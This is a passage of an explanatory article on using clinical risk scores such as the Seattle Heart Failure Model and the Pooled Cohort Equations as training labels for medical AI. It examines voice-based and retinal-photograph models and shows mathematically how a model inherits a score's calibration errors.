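# Training medical AI on a clinical risk score that was validated in other patients

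## Risk scores, training labels and the populations behind them

A clinical risk score is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely some event is within a set time. Doctors use these scores to decide who needs closer follow-up, who might benefit from an implanted device, and when to talk with a patient about the end of life. Developers of medical AI have also used them as training labels when a dataset doesn't record what eventually happened to the patients. They compute a score for each patient and train a model to predict it. The model's quality then depends on how accurate the score is for those patients, and a score that works well in one group can be badly wrong in another.

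### Labels and ground truth

Developers usually build predictive models of this kind by supervised learning. They collect examples, each pairing an input (such as a chest X-ray, a voice recording or a row of blood results) with a label, the value the model should predict for that patient. The model starts with arbitrary parameters. A training algorithm runs the examples through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the trained model on new patients by comparing its predictions with their labels.

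This procedure does not check the labels. The ground truth is the set of values that a developer treats as correct in training and testing, whether or not they match what really happened. For a model of mortality, the obvious choice is an outcome label, such as whether the patient died within a year. Outcome labels are slow and awkward to get because a one-year label requires a year of follow-up for every patient, and often a link to death records. A developer can instead compute a score label from an existing risk score as soon as the score's inputs are available. In 2024, for example, researchers trying to predict mortality from the voices of hospitalised heart failure patients used the Seattle Heart Failure Model (SHFM), a formula from 2006, as their ground truth.

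### How researchers derive and validate a score

Researchers begin with a derivation cohort, a group of patients whose characteristics they record at the start and whom they then follow to see who dies and when. They fit a statistical model to these data, in heart failure often a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which patients are dying at a given moment. The Cox model assigns each characteristic a hazard ratio (HR), the factor by which that characteristic multiplies the rate. The score adds up the natural logarithms of the hazard ratios, each multiplied by the patient's value *x* for that characteristic:

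score = *x*₁ ln(HR₁) + *x*₂ ln(HR₂) + …

Survival to time *t* then follows from the baseline survival S₀(*t*), which is the survival of a patient whose score is zero:

S(*t*) = S₀(*t*)^exp(score)

Suppose a patient has two risk factors, with hazard ratios of 1.5 and 2. Then exp(score) is 3, and the patient's hazard is three times the baseline. If 95% of patients at baseline risk survive a year, this patient's chance of surviving a year is 0.95³, or about 86%. The hazard ratios determine how patients rank by risk. The overall level of risk depends on the baseline survival, which researchers estimate from the death rate in their own cohort.

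A formula tends to fit the patients it came from, so researchers also have to test it. Occhino, Musa and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic models in populations with heart failure*, distinguish internal validation, which assesses performance within the development dataset, from external validation, which uses an independent population. The two can be hard to tell apart. GWTG-HF, a widely used score for patients in hospital, came from an American quality programme that collected data at 287 hospitals between January 2005 and June 2007. According to the 2017 paper *Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models*, its developers built the score on 27,850 patients and validated it on 11,933 others from the same programme. Both groups received care during the same years, and researchers tested the score elsewhere later.

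A score's source population is the patients in whom researchers derived or validated it. Its target population is the patients on whom someone will use the score, or a model trained on it. A validation study is evidence about the target population only to the extent that the two populations are similar.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is a score's ability to rank patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as the C-statistic. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two patients who died had predicted risks of 30% and 12%, and two who survived had risks of 20% and 5%, the score correctly ranks three of the four possible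 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, so the AUC is 0.75.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a score gives each of 200 patients a 10% risk of death, about 20 of them should die if the score is well calibrated. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is the number of events that occurred divided by the number predicted. If 30 patients die, the O/E ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and the score has underestimated their risk.

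A score can discriminate well but be badly calibrated, because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all four risks in the AUC example gives 15%, 6%, 10% and 2.5%. The score still ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.75. But the expected number of deaths halves, so the O/E ratio doubles. Roughly the same thing happens with the Cox formula when the hazard ratios hold in a new population but the baseline survival does not.

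An O/E ratio near 1 can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a score might predict a 5% risk of death for each of 100 patients and a 25% risk for each of another 100, which implies 30 deaths in total. If 10 patients die in the low-risk group and 20 in the high-risk group, the overall ratio is exactly 1, even though the predicted risk was half the observed death rate in the first group and too high in the second. Researchers therefore usually check calibration within bands of predicted risk as well as overall.

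Occhino and colleagues reviewed 58 prognostic models for heart failure and found that 86% had undergone some form of internal or external validation, but the large majority of the studies did not report calibration. A heart failure score described as "validated" may therefore have been shown to rank patients by risk, without evidence that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome.

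### The Seattle Heart Failure Model

In heart failure, a structural or functional problem of the heart causes symptoms such as breathlessness and fluid retention. Annual mortality ranges from 5% to 75%. In *The Seattle Heart Failure Model* (2006), Wayne Levy, Dariush Mozaffarian, David Linker and their co-authors aimed to estimate individual patients' outlook more accurately.

The Seattle Heart Failure Model was derived from data on 1,125 very ill patients in PRAISE, a trial of the blood pressure drug amlodipine that recruited in the early 1990s. According to the University of Washington's website for the model, they were in classes 3B to 4 of the New York Heart Association (NYHA) scale, which means they had symptoms on slight exertion or at rest. Their left ventricles pumped out less than 30% of the blood they held with each beat (the ejection fraction), compared with more than half in a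 healthy heart. All took diuretics and ACE inhibitors, a standard class of heart failure drug, and 403 died during follow-up.

A stepwise Cox analysis picked out 15 predictors of survival in this cohort:

- age, sex, NYHA class, ejection fraction, systolic blood pressure, and whether blocked coronary arteries had caused the heart failure
- haemoglobin, the percentage of lymphocytes among white blood cells, uric acid, sodium and cholesterol
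- diuretic dose per kilogram, and use of potassium-sparing diuretics, statins or allopurinol, a gout drug

The full model has more inputs than this because the developers also wanted it to show what adding a drug or a device would do for a patient. They could not estimate all of those effects from PRAISE. Everyone in it took an ACE inhibitor, for instance, so there was no untreated group for comparison. For treatments missing from the PRAISE data, the developers took hazard ratios from the published literature. In *Prophylactic ICD Survival Benefit Prediction*, Rav-Acha, Dadon and colleagues (2024) count 24 inputs, 14 continuous and 10 categorical, and call the calculation impractical to do by hand, so doctors use a web calculator.

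The SHFM combines data from one trial's patients with treatment effects from other studies, which made external validation especially important. Its developers tested it in five further cohorts with 9,942 patients. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists these as three drug trials (ELITE2, Val-HeFT and RENAISSANCE) and two observational cohorts drawn from clinics, one at the University of Washington and one from IN-CHF, an Italian registry of outpatients.

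The table gives predicted and actual one-year survival. The 2006 abstract lists the five validation results without cohort names, so the letters follow the abstract's order, not the order of the names above. The last column is actual mortality divided by predicted mortality, both calculated from the survival figures.

| Cohort | Predicted one-year survival | Actual one-year survival | O/E ratio for deaths |
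|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation (PRAISE) | 73.4% | 74.3% | 0.97 |
| Validation A | 90.5% | 88.5% | 1.21 |
| Validation B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Validation C | 83.8% | 83.3% | 1.03 |
| Validation D | 90.9% | 91.0% | 0.99 |
| Validation E | 89.6% | 86.7% | 1.28 |

The developers called this accuracy excellent, which seems fair for survival, where the largest error was 2.9 percentage points. That is a good result for a formula derived from a cohort in which about a quarter of patients died within a year, since only 9% to 17% died in these cohorts. The model looks less accurate when measured by deaths. Because most patients survive the year, a small gap in survival can be a large proportional gap in mortality, and in two of the five cohorts mortality was 21% and 28% higher than the model implied. These errors are modest for a doctor who wants a rough prognosis, but they show that the O/E ratio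 already varied between groups of outpatients.

The model's overall AUC was 0.729 (95% confidence interval 0.714 to 0.744). This means that, given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 73% of the time. Two-year survival was 92.8% for patients with the lowest score and 10.8% for those with a score of 4. Occhino and colleagues later found similar ranking ability when they pooled five studies that applied the SHFM at one year, with a C-statistic of 0.71 (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.78).

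Rav-Acha and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual survival in the validation patients. That correlation describes how well average predictions track average survival across groups, while the AUC of 0.73 describes how well the model separates individuals. A developer who uses the SHFM as a label needs a value for each patient, and at that level its accuracy is moderate even in the populations where it did well.

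### Validated in whom, where and when

All six of the original cohorts consisted of ambulatory patients, who were well enough to attend a clinic or trial visit. Most had a reduced ejection fraction, so Wei and colleagues class the SHFM among the models for that type of heart failure. Trial participants also differ from other patients because trials commonly exclude people with serious additional illnesses and monitor the rest closely. Rav-Acha and colleagues raise this concern about another score, which came from a single American trial whose patients received such careful treatment and follow-up that they may not represent ordinary patients.

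*Use of Risk Models to Predict Death in the Next Year* (2017) shows how much this can matter, even among outpatients. The researchers computed the SHFM for 10,930 ambulatory adults with heart failure in three health systems. The patients' median age was 77. The model predicted that 9.7% would die within a year, but 15.9% did, an O/E ratio of about 1.6. Its C-statistic was 0.66, lower than in the original validation but well above chance. Another score, MAGGIC, built from some 30 cohort studies, predicted 17.5% for the same people. Some of the SHFM's underprediction may come from gaps in the health records, which the researchers filled with estimated values. But a developer who takes labels from routine records will face the same gaps.

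The care setting matters as well as the patients. Twelve years after the SHFM appeared, Williams and Agarwal (2018), in *Applying the Seattle Heart Failure Model in the Office Setting*, noted that nobody had validated it for ordinary office visits and treated its performance there as an open question. Office visits are much closer to the setting of the original cohorts than hospital admissions are.

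A score's baseline survival also depends on the care its derivation cohort received at the time. For the SHFM, that means care in the early 1990s, with adjustments for some later treatments. The 2006 inputs do not include sacubitril-valsartan or the SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors began prescribing for heart failure well after that date and which some newer scores take into account. If such drugs lengthen lives, a score without them will tend to overestimate risk in patients who take them. The error in the three health systems ran the other way, so a score's age alone does not show whether it will overestimate or underestimate risk.

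Finally, a validation covers only a limited span of follow-up. The SHFM's developers designed it to predict survival at one, two and three years. Their 9,942 validation patients contributed 17,307 person-years, an average of about 1.7 years each. A five-year risk from the same formula would extrapolate beyond the original validation.

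## Two models trained on a risk score instead of outcomes

### Why developers use score labels

The further ahead a model predicts, the longer its developers must wait for outcome labels. Five-year labels for patients who entered hospital in the summer of 2023 will not be complete until 2028. Labels for ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke take twice as long, and by then doctors may be using different treatments. Follow-up is also expensive and rarely complete, since some patients move away or change hospitals.

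Many useful datasets have no follow-up. A screening programme for diabetic eye disease may hold thousands of retinal photographs, along with blood pressure and cholesterol readings, but no record of who later had a heart attack. Developers can use a risk score to label all of those patients at once.

A score label can also be easier to learn from than a rare event, especially when the dataset is small. Suppose 1,000 people each have a ten-year risk of around 5%. About 50 of them will have an event, and chance plays a large part in which 50. A score gives the developers 1,000 graded values, and two people with the same characteristics always get the same score.

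Sometimes the score is the right thing to predict. American doctors have long used a risk score to help decide who should take statins, and that score requires a blood test. The score is the correct label for a model meant to find people who would score above the treatment threshold if they had the test. Anyone the model flags by mistake is sent for the blood test, which corrects the error. Training on a score is much harder to defend when developers present the model's output as the patient's risk of dying, because agreement with the score is only indirect evidence that the model predicts death.

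### A voice model for hospitalised heart failure patients

Sarsil, Ahmadli and colleagues (2024), in *Voice-Driven Mortality Prediction in Hospitalized Heart Failure Patients*, set out to predict five-year mortality from speech. The idea is plausible because the fluid that builds up in heart failure can reach the lungs and affect breathing and the voice. In 2020, Elad Maor and colleagues had already linked a vocal biomarker to hospitalisation and death in heart failure patients.

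The study included 29 patients, 26 of them men, who were admitted to hospital between June and September 2023 with acute decompensated heart failure, a sudden worsening of heart failure. All already had chronic heart failure and an ejection fraction below 40%. The researchers excluded people with moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease, very poor kidney function, or breathing trouble that affected their reading, so the sample left out some of the sickest patients on a typical ward.

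Each patient read six sentences in Turkish, held the vowels "a" and "i", and answered everyday questions. Cardiologists recorded everyone on the same iPhone, 20 to 30 cm from the mouth. Software extracted 494 measurements per patient, such as how much pitch and loudness varied from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

With 494 measurements and 29 patients, some measurements will match almost any label by chance. The researchers cut the number down in two steps. They first kept the 10 measurements that shared the most information with the label across repeated samples of the training data, and then removed the least useful of these one at a time until five remained. The five went into a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement *x* by a learned weight θ and converts the sum into a probability:

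*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁*x*₁ + … + θ₅*x*₅))

The model predicts a label of 1 if *p* is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The labels came from the SHFM's estimate of five-year mortality. Patients with an estimate above 50% got a 1 and those below got a 0, which put 14 patients in the higher-risk group and 15 in the lower-risk group.

#### What the researchers found

They first trained the model on 18 patients and tested it on the other 11. It matched the label for 9 of the 11, or 82%. A decision tree and a random forest also scored 82%. In a second test, the researchers trained the model 29 times, each time leaving out one patient and predicting that patient's label. It was right for 24 of the 29, or 83%, while always guessing the more common label would have been right for 15. The voices therefore seem to carry some information about the label, but the sample is tiny, and a 95% confidence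 interval for 24 out of 29 runs from roughly 66% to 92%.

The researchers then added NT-proBNP, a substance whose level in the blood rises when the heart is under strain. They describe the improvement as significant, but in the second test the number of patients the model got right rose from 24 to 25.

They also report that the model's output differed between the two groups (p < 0.001). This adds little, because they had trained the model to separate those groups and included the training patients in the comparison.

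A rule that calls every patient in NYHA class IV (symptoms at rest) higher-risk and everyone else lower-risk matches the label for 24 of the 29 patients, the same number as the voice model. Nine of the 14 higher-risk patients were in class IV, and none of the lower-risk patients were. The rule does this well partly because NYHA class is one of the SHFM's inputs. A voice test could still be useful where no doctor is available to assess symptoms, but in this sample it was no more accurate than the NYHA class that doctors had already recorded.

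#### Agreement with the SHFM, not with deaths

The researchers did not use data on deaths to train or test the model, and every accuracy figure measures agreement with the SHFM. Sarsil and colleagues nevertheless compare their results with those of a deep learning system that predicted recorded deaths, and call their own model "comparable to, and even slightly better than, existing models". Matching a formula's output is a different task from predicting who will die, and may well be easier.

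The voice model avoids the common problem of defining features, which are model inputs that are also used to compute the label. Neither the five voice measurements nor NT-proBNP is used to calculate the SHFM score, so the model's agreement with it isn't circular.

NT-proBNP also gives the label some independent support. It averaged about 19,800 in the higher-risk group and 8,100 in the lower-risk group, which suggests that the SHFM did separate sicker patients from less sick ones. Differences in medication are less informative because the SHFM uses diuretic dose and statin use in its calculation, so the groups were likely to differ in these whatever happened to the patients later. The higher-risk patients took more of the diuretic furosemide, and 29% of them took lipid-lowering drugs, compared with 80% of the lower-risk group.

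The data also seem to contain an error. Systolic blood pressure in the higher-risk group averages 182.57 with a standard deviation of 275.74, which is impossible for real blood pressures. One entry of about 1,140 and 13 of about 109 would produce almost exactly these figures, so someone may have typed an extra zero. Systolic pressure is an input to the SHFM, so if the same entry went into the calculator, one of the 29 labels came from a false reading.

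#### How the researchers justify the label

Sarsil and colleagues describe the SHFM as a tool that cardiologists use to estimate prognosis and that has convenient online calculators. They base the 50% threshold on population studies in which 50–60% of people with chronic heart failure survive five years, and add that this threshold splits their sample almost evenly.

An even split makes training easier, but the threshold discards much of the information in the SHFM's estimates. Patients with estimates of 51% and 95% get the same label, while patients with 49% and 51% get opposite ones. The threshold also makes the labels sensitive to calibration, because if the SHFM underestimates risk in these patients, some of those labelled 0 had a true risk above 50%. The population studies describe chronic heart failure in general, while these patients were in hospital because they had suddenly got worse.

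In their discussion, the researchers call using the SHFM as ground truth a limitation, because its developers designed and tested it on outpatients, and say that it may be less suitable for people in hospital or with other serious illnesses. Their conclusion, however, mentions only "minor constraints in areas like sample size and gender distribution". The label is a more basic problem than either, because a larger and more balanced sample would give a more precise estimate of how well voices predict the SHFM but would not show how well they predict death.

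### A retinal model for ten-year cardiovascular risk

A 2024 retinal study, *Development and validation of a deep-learning model*, used the same approach with over a thousand times as many people. Its label came from the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), an American formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. The PCE use age, sex, race, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, blood pressure medication, and total and HDL cholesterol. A score of 7.5% or more counted as elevated risk.

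The researchers used 89,894 photographs of the retina from 44,176 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 96% of the participants were white and 5% had diabetes. They trained the model on photographs from 35,570 participants and kept those from the other 8,606 for testing.

The model's first networks check that the photograph is usable. Another 45 neural networks then estimate several of the PCE formula's inputs from the image, including systolic blood pressure, smoking status and cholesterol, along with other features such as signs of diabetic eye disease. A final network predicts the PCE score from these estimates and three more of the formula's inputs, the person's real age, sex and race.

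Age, sex and race are defining features, and they account for most of the model's agreement with the score. The researchers tested this by running the model without the photographs. In the table, sensitivity is the share of people with an elevated PCE score whom the model flagged, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it did not flag.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
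| UK Biobank, without photographs | 0.84 | 70% | 88% |
| UK Biobank, full model | 0.89 | 84% | 90% |
| US patients with diabetes, full model | 0.90 | 52% | 95% |
| US patients with diabetes, after a correction | not given | 94% | 72% |

The photographs helped, especially with sensitivity, but the AUC of 0.89 was only slightly higher than the 0.84 from age, sex and race alone. These AUCs also measure how well the model identifies people with a high risk score, not people who go on to have a heart attack.

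Unlike the voice study, this one included a check against participants' later heart attacks and strokes, which UK Biobank records. Of the people the PCE placed in the elevated group, 7.5% had an event, as did 7.5% of those the model placed there. In the non-elevated groups, the rates were 2.2% for the PCE and 2.0% for the model. The model therefore separated higher-risk from lower-risk people about as well as the PCE did, without a blood test. This is evidence that the model is useful in people like the UK Biobank participants.

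Based on the same figures, the PCE appears to have overestimated the average risk in its elevated group, unless the records missed some events. Everyone in that group had a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, so the average prediction must have been higher, but only 7.5% had an event. The same reasoning applies to the model.

#### The external test

The researchers then tested the model on 8,969 American patients from the EyePACS 10K dataset. These patients were very different from the UK Biobank participants. Only 5.8% were non-Hispanic white, and 99.9% had diabetes.

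The AUC barely changed, so the model still ranked patients in much the same order as the PCE. But its predictions averaged 3.6 percentage points lower than the PCE scores. The model put only 30% of the patients in the elevated group, compared with 52% for the PCE, which is why the model's sensitivity fell to 52%.

The researchers responded with a "diabetes modifier", a correction that they worked out after seeing these results. It adds the following number of percentage points to the model's prediction, or nothing if the number is negative:

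−10.4156 + 0.3560 × age − 4.5422 (for women only) − 0.5410 × predicted risk

The correction raises a predicted risk of 5% to about 13.2% for a 60-year-old man and to 8.7% for a woman of the same age. Both predictions move from well below the 7.5% threshold to above it. With the correction, sensitivity rose to 94%, specificity fell to 72%, and the average difference from the PCE almost disappeared.

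EyePACS 10K had no record of heart attacks or strokes after the photographs were taken, so the external test could show whether the model agreed with the PCE in a new population, but not whether either was accurate. When the two disagreed, the researchers treated the PCE as correct and adjusted the model to match.

The correction may have been a mistake. The researchers cite evidence that the PCE overestimate risk in many people with diabetes. The equations treat diabetes as either present or absent, so someone with a recent, mild diagnosis gets the same adjustment as someone who has had poorly controlled diabetes for decades. A photograph of the retina can show some of the damage diabetes has done to the blood vessels, so the model's lower predictions might have been closer to patients' true risk, though there is no way to tell without outcome data. If they were closer, the correction made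 the model less accurate while improving every published measure of its performance.

### How accurate the Pooled Cohort Equations were

Evidence about the formula's accuracy was available well before the retinal study. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* (Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues, 2019) pooled external validations of the PCE and two older American scores. It included 38 studies with 112 validations, 61 of which tested the PCE.

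All three scores overestimated risk on average. The pooled O/E ratios for men and women ranged from 0.58 to 0.79 across the three scores. If that error applied evenly, a predicted risk of 7.5% would correspond to a real risk of about 4.4% to 5.9%. The overestimation was greatest in high-risk people and in European populations, which is a concern for a model trained on British participants. However, the PCE underestimated risk in Chinese and Korean groups.

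The researchers suggest several causes. The scores rely partly on data from the 1970s, before statins, and better treatment since then has probably prevented some of the events the scores predict. Some validation studies may also have missed events.

These errors affect the labels because the retinal study turned the score into a yes-or-no label at 7.5%. Damen and colleagues compared average predicted and observed risks within groups of patients. They found that 17% of people were in groups where the predicted risk was above 7.5% but the observed risk was below it, and only 1% were in groups with the opposite error. Most wrong labels of this kind would therefore mark people as having elevated risk when they do not.

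The review provides little evidence about the American test patients because it excluded studies of people with diabetes. The 7.5% threshold also fits these patients poorly, because in the guidelines that Damen and colleagues describe, it applied to people without diabetes.

### A new formula replaces the old label

The 2026 guideline of the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, as Khan and Eaton summarise it in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, recommends the newer PREVENT equations in place of the PCE. According to a table from the guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the PCE but is much better calibrated, and its risk estimates tend to be 40–50% lower.

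The treatment thresholds have also changed. The guideline recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a ten-year PREVENT risk of 5% or more and lists them as reasonable from 3%. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes 3% as roughly equivalent to the old PCE threshold of 7.5%.

The retinal study's ground truth is therefore out of date. The same person might have a risk of 8% under the PCE and 4% to 5% under PREVENT. Because the two formulas rank people similarly, a model trained on the PCE may still be good at picking out those at higher risk. But doctors can't use its percentages with the new thresholds unless its developers adjust or retrain it.

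### Later studies

Toku, the company that funded the retinal study, has since tested a retinal system called CLAiR in a prospective trial. The American College of Cardiology's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) reports the results for 874 people aged 40 to 75 at ten American clinics. None had known atherosclerosis or took lipid-lowering drugs, so they matched the people the 7.5% threshold was meant for much more closely than the EyePACS patients did.

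CLAiR identified 91.1% of people with a standard risk score of 7.5% or more, and correctly cleared 86.2% of the rest. Since 26% of participants had an elevated score, about three in ten of those it flagged would have had a score below the threshold. The researchers calculated the standard score from measurements taken at the same visit, so the trial again tested agreement with a score, not prediction of events. That fits the use described by Michael McConnell, the study's lead author and Toku's chief health officer, who says the system would not replace a standard evaluation but could alert people who have never had one. The trial's choice of score is less satisfactory, because the new guideline had come out about two weeks before McConnell presented the results.

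A South Korean competitor, Mediwhale (2026), reached the American market first, announcing on 27 November that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its retinal software for assessing cardiovascular risk. Yesil (2026) points out in *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* that the clearance does not show that patients who use the software do better in the long run. Asia Business Daily reports that the software uses technology that assesses calcium deposits in the coronary arteries from the retina. Doctors can measure this calcium with a CT scan, so a developer can use a measurement of the patient's own arteries as the training label instead of a risk formula. The calcium measurement is still a stand-in for heart attacks and strokes, but it doesn't depend on a risk score's calibration.

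Voice researchers have also moved towards real outcomes. *Pre-symptomatic detection of impending decompensation in heart failure through voice data (PRE-DETECT-HF)* describes a study at several hospitals of 123 patients admitted with acute decompensated heart failure, the same condition as in the 2024 voice study. The researchers are following the patients after discharge to see how many heart failure events the voice software detects in advance. The study addresses a shorter-term question than five-year mortality. The 29 patients in the 2024 study could also provide some outcome labels. Three years have passed since the last of them joined, so the researchers could already compare the SHFM's one-, two- and three-year predictions with the number who died.

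## What a model learns when its label is a score

A model trained on a risk score learns the average score of patients who share the same inputs. If that average is below the patients' true risk, the model's predictions will be too low by the same amount, and collecting more data will not correct them. Random mistakes in individual scores do less harm because they tend to cancel out.

### The average score of similar patients

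Let X be the model's inputs, such as voice measurements. S is the score, expressed as a probability of death, and Y is the outcome, which is 1 if the patient dies within the period and 0 if not. The developers want the true risk p(*x*) = E[Y | X = *x*], the proportion of patients with inputs *x* who die. Without outcome data, they train the model to predict S instead.

Developers often train a model by minimising its squared error. Suppose two patients have scores of 20% and 40% but the same inputs, so the model must give both the same prediction. If it predicts 20%, the squared errors are 0 and 0.04. If it predicts 30%, they are 0.01 each, which halves the total.

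The average is always the best choice. Write f(*x*) for the model's prediction and m(*x*) = E[S | X = *x*] for the average score of patients with inputs *x*. For these patients, the average squared error is

E[(f(*x*) − S)² | X = *x*] = (f(*x*) − m(*x*))² + Var(S | X = *x*)

The last term is the variance of the scores among patients with the same inputs, which does not depend on the model's predictions. The other term is zero only when f(*x*) = m(*x*), so a flexible enough model with enough data ends up close to m(*x*). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for models trained on weaker models' labels.

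A retinal study shows this averaging in real data. Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, used Life's Essential 8 as their ground truth, an American Heart Association score from 0 to 100 based on diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood glucose and blood pressure. They trained a network to predict the score from photographs and tested it on 25,750 other people. The network was nearly right about the average score of people with similar predictions, but far off for many individuals. In the quarter with the lowest predictions, the predictions averaged 64.7 and the real scores 64.4, although individual scores ranged from 18.75 to 97.5. The averages also agreed to within a point in the next two quarters.

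The difference between the true risk and the model's prediction therefore has two parts:

p(*x*) − f(*x*) = b(*x*) + (m(*x*) − f(*x*)), where b(*x*) = E[Y − S | X = *x*]

The part in brackets is the learning error, which shrinks as the developers add patients. The other part, b(*x*), is the inherited error. It measures the difference between the score and the outcome and does not involve f, so a larger network or longer training does not change it.

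Changing the inputs can change b(*x*) for particular patients, but not its average over the whole cohort. That average is E[Y] − E[S], the actual death rate minus the average score, and it does not depend on X. If developers replaced voice recordings with photographs or added a hundred blood tests, a model that had fully learned its label would still predict the same number of deaths as the score, and so would have the same O/E ratio.

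### A cohort of 1,000 inpatients

Imagine a score that underestimates risk in hospital, and 1,000 inpatients who fall into two equal groups.

| | Lower-score group | Higher-score group | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Score | 20% | 40% | 30% on average |
| True risk | 35% | 60% | 47.5% on average |
| Deaths the score implies | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Expected deaths | 175 | 300 | 475 |
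| Inherited error | 15 points | 20 points | 17.5 points on average |

A model that copies the score perfectly has no learning error, yet it predicts 300 deaths when 475 patients would die on average, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of about 1.6. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard deviation in the number of deaths is only about 15. If doctors gave extra follow-up to everyone with a risk above 30%, all 1,000 patients should qualify, but the model would select only half. On average, 175 of the 475 deaths would be in the other half.

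The AUC does not show any of this. With 475 deaths and 525 survivors, there are 249,375 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived. The model ranks 97,500 of these pairs correctly and 35,000 wrongly. In the other 116,875, both patients have the same prediction, so each pair counts as half. The AUC against deaths is therefore (97,500 + 58,437.5) / 249,375, or about 0.625. Predicting every patient's true risk would give the same AUC, because the true risks put the two groups in the same order.

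### Yes-or-no labels

Some developers turn the score into a yes-or-no label before training. The label L is 1 if the score is above a threshold *c*, and 0 otherwise. Putting L in place of S in the derivation gives a model that learns

E[L | X = *x*] = P(S > *c* | X = *x*)

This is the probability that the patient's score exceeds the threshold. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for logistic regression, leads to the same result. The voice model's output therefore estimates the probability that a patient's SHFM estimate is above 50%, which is not the patient's probability of dying.

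Suppose the label in the cohort of 1,000 is "score above 30%". A model with perfect information about the score outputs 0% for one group and 100% for the other, and its AUC against the label is 1.0. If someone mistook these outputs for risks of death, they would add up to 500 deaths, which is much closer to the expected 475 than the score's total of 300. The closeness is a coincidence, because the model's total is just the number of patients above the threshold. It would be 1,000 with a threshold of 10% and zero with a threshold of 50%.

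Most real inputs predict the score imperfectly. Suppose a voice test assigns patients to the correct group 80% of the time and carries no other information about who will die. Of the 500 patients it places in the higher-score group, 400 belong there. The 500 have an average score of 36% but an average true risk of 55%. The other 500 patients have an average score of 24% and an average true risk of 40%.

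The table compares the possible models. It treats every output as if it were a risk of death.

| Predictions | Values | Deaths implied | AUC against "score above 30%" | AUC against deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 35% and 60% | 475 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Perfect copy of the score | 20% and 40% | 300 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Perfect copy of the yes-or-no label | 0% and 100% | 500 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Voice test, trained on the score | 24% and 36% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
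| Voice test, trained on the yes-or-no label | 20% and 80% | 500 | 0.80 | 0.575 |

Developers without outcome data could calculate only the AUC against the label. For the voice test, they would report 0.80, although its AUC for predicting deaths is 0.575.

The score in this example at least ranks the two groups correctly. If the true risks were reversed, with 60% in the lower-score group and 35% in the higher-score group, a model that copied the score perfectly would still have an AUC of 1.0 against the label, but its AUC against deaths would be 0.375, which is worse than chance.

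### How a model can improve on its score

Researchers call a source of labels the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A student is sometimes more accurate than its teacher, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, credit Burns and colleagues with first finding this in language models in 2023. If it also happens with risk scores, a model trained on the SHFM might predict deaths better than the SHFM does.

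A model can be more accurate than the scores it is trained on if it averages out their random errors. Suppose typing mistakes and day-to-day variation in blood tests make each patient's score 10 points too high or too low at random, so that the scores are right only on average. A model that averages over 500 patients with the same inputs would typically be out by less than half a point (10/√500). With 14 patients, about half the number in the voice study, it would typically be out by nearly 3 points.

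This averaging does not remove an error that all the patients share. If the score is also 15 points too low for everyone in the group, its typical error is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, while the model's is about 15. The model is more accurate than the score it was trained on, but it still predicts 100 deaths where 175 are expected.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways for a student to outperform its teacher. The student can compensate for a teacher that fitted its training data too closely, or have a structure that suits the task better. It can also combine what it learns from the teacher with knowledge from its own earlier training to learn features the teacher could not capture. A voice model already trained on many hours of speech might detect signs of illness that the SHFM leaves out, but speech recordings alone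 would not give it the death rate among hospitalised patients.

Zhao and colleagues' retinal study provides evidence that a model trained to predict a score from photographs can pick up information about the risk of death that the score lacks. UK Biobank recorded 1,425 deaths among the test participants over a median of 12.7 years. The correlation between the network's predicted scores and the real scores was only 0.28. Yet people whose predicted score was one standard deviation higher had a 13% lower death rate (95% confidence interval 7% to 19%), even after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the real score, age, sex, income and other characteristics.

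The network's predictions also ranked people about as well as the real score did, but every model in that comparison included age and the other characteristics, which probably accounted for much of the accuracy. The study does not test calibration because Life's Essential 8 is not a probability. All the participants came from UK Biobank, so the photographs and labels in the training and test data came from the same kind of people.

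Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels are also fairly harmless. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains a result that Angluin and Laird published in 1988. Suppose each label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the patient's characteristics, and η is below one half. A model whose true error rate is R will then disagree with the labels at an expected rate of

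η + (1 − 2η)R

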